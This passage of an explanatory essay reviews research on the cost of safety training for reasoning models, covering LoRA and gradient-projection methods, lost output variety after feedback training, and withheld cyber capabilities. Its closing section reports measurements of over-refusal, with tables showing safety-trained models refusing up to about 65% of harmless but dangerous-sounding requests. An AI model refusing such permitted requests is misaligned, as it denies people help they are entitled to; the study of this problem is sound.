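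*Safety Tax* found that training on SafeChain lowered the science score of a model derived from DeepSeek's R1 by only one point, compared with seven for s1.1-32B. Because a DeepSeek model had written SafeChain, Huang and colleagues guessed that safety examples do less damage when they resemble what the model being trained would have written. But the safety gain was also smaller, with the share of harmful answers falling only from 50.7% to 42.1%.

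### Training that loses less

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this guess in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. Before training a model on safety examples, they had the model rewrite each one in its own words. If the new version rambled or commented on the task, they used the original instead. The table shows the results for s1.1-7B. Before any safety training, this model scored 57.8% on four reasoning tests and gave safe responses to 38.3% of harmful requests.

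| Safety examples | Reasoning, original wording | Reasoning, reworded | Safe responses, original wording | Safe responses, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

With R1-ACT, rewording the training examples doubled the reasoning score without reducing safety. More than half of the loss in reasoning therefore came from how the examples were written rather than what they taught, though even the best version scored nine points below the original model. Xie and colleagues also found that ten examples were enough to make the model refuse effectively, and they infer that safety training mostly activates knowledge the model already has.

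Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, kept the DirectRefusal examples and changed how the training alters the network. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the weights and learns a small correction to add to them. For a table of weights W, the corrected table is

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

where B and A are two much smaller tables, r is the width they share, and α sets the size of the correction. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million weights. With r = 1, B and A together contain only 8,000 numbers.

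Xue and Mirzasoleiman expected that a small correction could teach a model to refuse while disturbing little else, because earlier research had found that refusal depends on only a few directions in a model's activity. In tests on three models with 7 to 14 billion weights, the corrected models were about as safe as fully retrained ones, and their reasoning performance stayed close to the original. Some scores fell slightly, such as the largest model's in programming, while the smallest model improved on every reasoning test. The method did not work for a model without reasoning training. They did not test jailbreaks, so it is unknown how robust the refusals are.

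Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, train for safety and reasoning together. At each step of training, the safety examples suggest a change to the weights, s, and a set of reasoning problems suggests another, r. If the two partly oppose each other, the method removes the part of s that would undo r:

s′ = s − (s·r / ‖r‖²) r, whenever s·r is negative

Suppose a network had only two weights, with s = (3, −1) and r = (0, 1). The safety change s would lower the second weight, but improving on the reasoning problems requires raising it. Since s·r = −1, the adjusted change is s′ = (3, 0), which affects only the first weight. Sun and colleagues prove that any harm to reasoning from a sequence of such steps becomes negligible when the steps are small.

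The team says its method effectively eliminates the safety tax, and the averages for a model with 7 billion weights nearly support this claim. The model's safety score rose from 44.0% to 92.8%, while its score for general ability fell only from 65.5% to 64.8%. But its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. The proof covers only performance on problems like those used in training, so other skills can still suffer. The team also applied the method to DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. Its score for safety in written reasoning rose from 38.0% to 73.0%, and its score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

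*Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) even reports small performance gains from adding a term to safety training that favours responses whose reasoning and answer are both safe. The model became safer and scored higher on all four reasoning tests. The comparison was with the same training without that term, so it does not show that safety training as a whole leaves performance unharmed.

The 31-point loss in *Safety Tax* was thus mostly due to the method used. Later methods made models nearly as safe with much smaller losses, though most still lowered scores on at least one test. Whether a better method would eliminate the remaining loss is unknown, and almost all of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones.

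### Variety after feedback training

Tests whose questions each have one right answer can miss a loss of variety in a model's output. A model might still solve every problem while producing fewer kinds of story, joke or hypothesis. This loss matters for the argument from error because a checker can only choose among ideas that the generator produces.

Feedback training seems to narrow a model's output. Robert Kirk and colleagues reported in 2023 that models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback performed better on unfamiliar inputs than models trained only on examples, but gave much less varied answers to the same prompt.

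The formula for the ideal aligned model multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/λ), where λ is the penalty on drift. This helps explain how a mild preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model. Suppose a base model is equally likely to begin a story in a familiar way or an unusual one, and people slightly prefer the familiar opening, giving it a reward 0.2 higher. If λ is 0.1, the familiar opening becomes e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the unusual one, and the aligned model uses it 88% of the time. If λ is 0.05, the figure is 98%.

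That example does not involve ethics. Suppose a model is equally likely to produce any of ten ideas, and a moral rule forbids one of them. If the other nine earn the same reward, each rises from 10% to about 11%, and the model remains as varied as before among the permitted ideas. In practice, raters may also mark down dark or provocative stories that break no rule, and a model may overgeneralise their caution. These effects come from particular judgements rather than from having a rule.

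*Verbalized Sampling*, an October 2025 paper by Jiayi Zhang and colleagues, attributes the loss of variety in models' output to raters' preference for familiar text. It also found that changing the prompt restores some of that variety. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee, each with an estimate of its probability, instead of one joke. In creative writing, this made the output about 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as ordinary prompting did. Changing the prompt doesn't change the weights, so the model must still have been able to produce the more varied output.

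These findings support part of the claim that constraint harms creativity. Training a generator to please people can make it less inventive, as Deutsch would expect. But the findings do not show that ethical limits cause this loss, and the success of a simple prompt suggests that developers can keep the training and still recover some of the variety.

### Ability that a developer withholds

A model that declines a task gets the same score as a model that cannot do it. The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks and cyberdefence, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, claims lead over Claude Fable 5.1 in coding...* (Free Press Journal, September 2026). A tester who gave it such tasks might conclude that it was weak at them.

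An early version of OpenAI's Astra completed simulated attacks for the AI Security Institute with the filters off, so we know its refusals are not due to a lack of ability. OpenAI claims that Astra leads in cybersecurity, and Axios reported that the company would limit the model's full abilities to a small group of testers. A developer can therefore restrict what a very capable model does for most users without first making it less capable.

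After s1.1-7B was trained on DirectRefusal, its score on one mathematics test fell from 81.4% to 10.2%. The training may have damaged the model's mathematical skill, or the short examples may have taught it to stop reasoning too soon. Researchers could test which explanation is right by asking the trained model to reason for longer, or by retraining it briefly on a few mathematics problems. If the score recovered quickly, the model had kept most of its ability. *EvalSafetyGap* notes that studies have located parts of some networks associated with refusal. This suggests that some refusals can be separated from other abilities, but not that all safety training works this way.

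LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, so removing the correction restores the original model exactly, including any performance it had lost. But this also removes the safety gains, so LoRA is a poor option for a model that anyone can download.

### Harmless requests that models refuse

Withholding an ability still disadvantages people with a good reason to use it. The public version of Astra does not help a network administrator test her own company's defences. Models also refuse requests that merely sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer, a problem researchers call over-refusal.

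Sun and colleagues measured it in November 2026 on three sets of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The table compares several ways of training the same 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model.

| Training | Harmless requests refused | Safe responses to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 51.7% |
| SafeChain | 2.0% | 59.3% |
| SAVeR² with harmless examples | 22.3% | 96.1% |
| STAR-1 | 35.0% | 94.3% |
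| SAVeR² without harmless examples | 47.7% | 99.0% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 64.7% | 97.1% |

These prompts are deliberately misleading, so the rates would be much lower in everyday use, but they still show a loss that the reasoning scores don't measure. The version of SAVeR² that kept almost all of its general ability has the same safety results as the version trained without harmless examples, so the two appear to be the same model. If so, the version that kept its general ability also refused nearly half of these harmless requests.

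Some of the over-refusal clearly comes from the training method. When its training data included harmless examples, SAVeR² refused fewer harmless requests than STAR-1 and responded safely to more of the harmful ones. But adding those examples lowered SAVeR²'s rate of safe responses from 99.0% to 96.1%, and the model still refused harmless requests far more often than it had before any safety training.

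A more intelligent model should be better at telling a dangerous request from one that only sounds dangerous, but some requests do not contain enough information for anyone to tell. If 1,000 people send the same message asking how to break into a certain kind of server, and 990 of them are administrators testing their own machines, a model that has only the message must help all of them or none. To help only the 990, the developer needs a way to find out who is asking.
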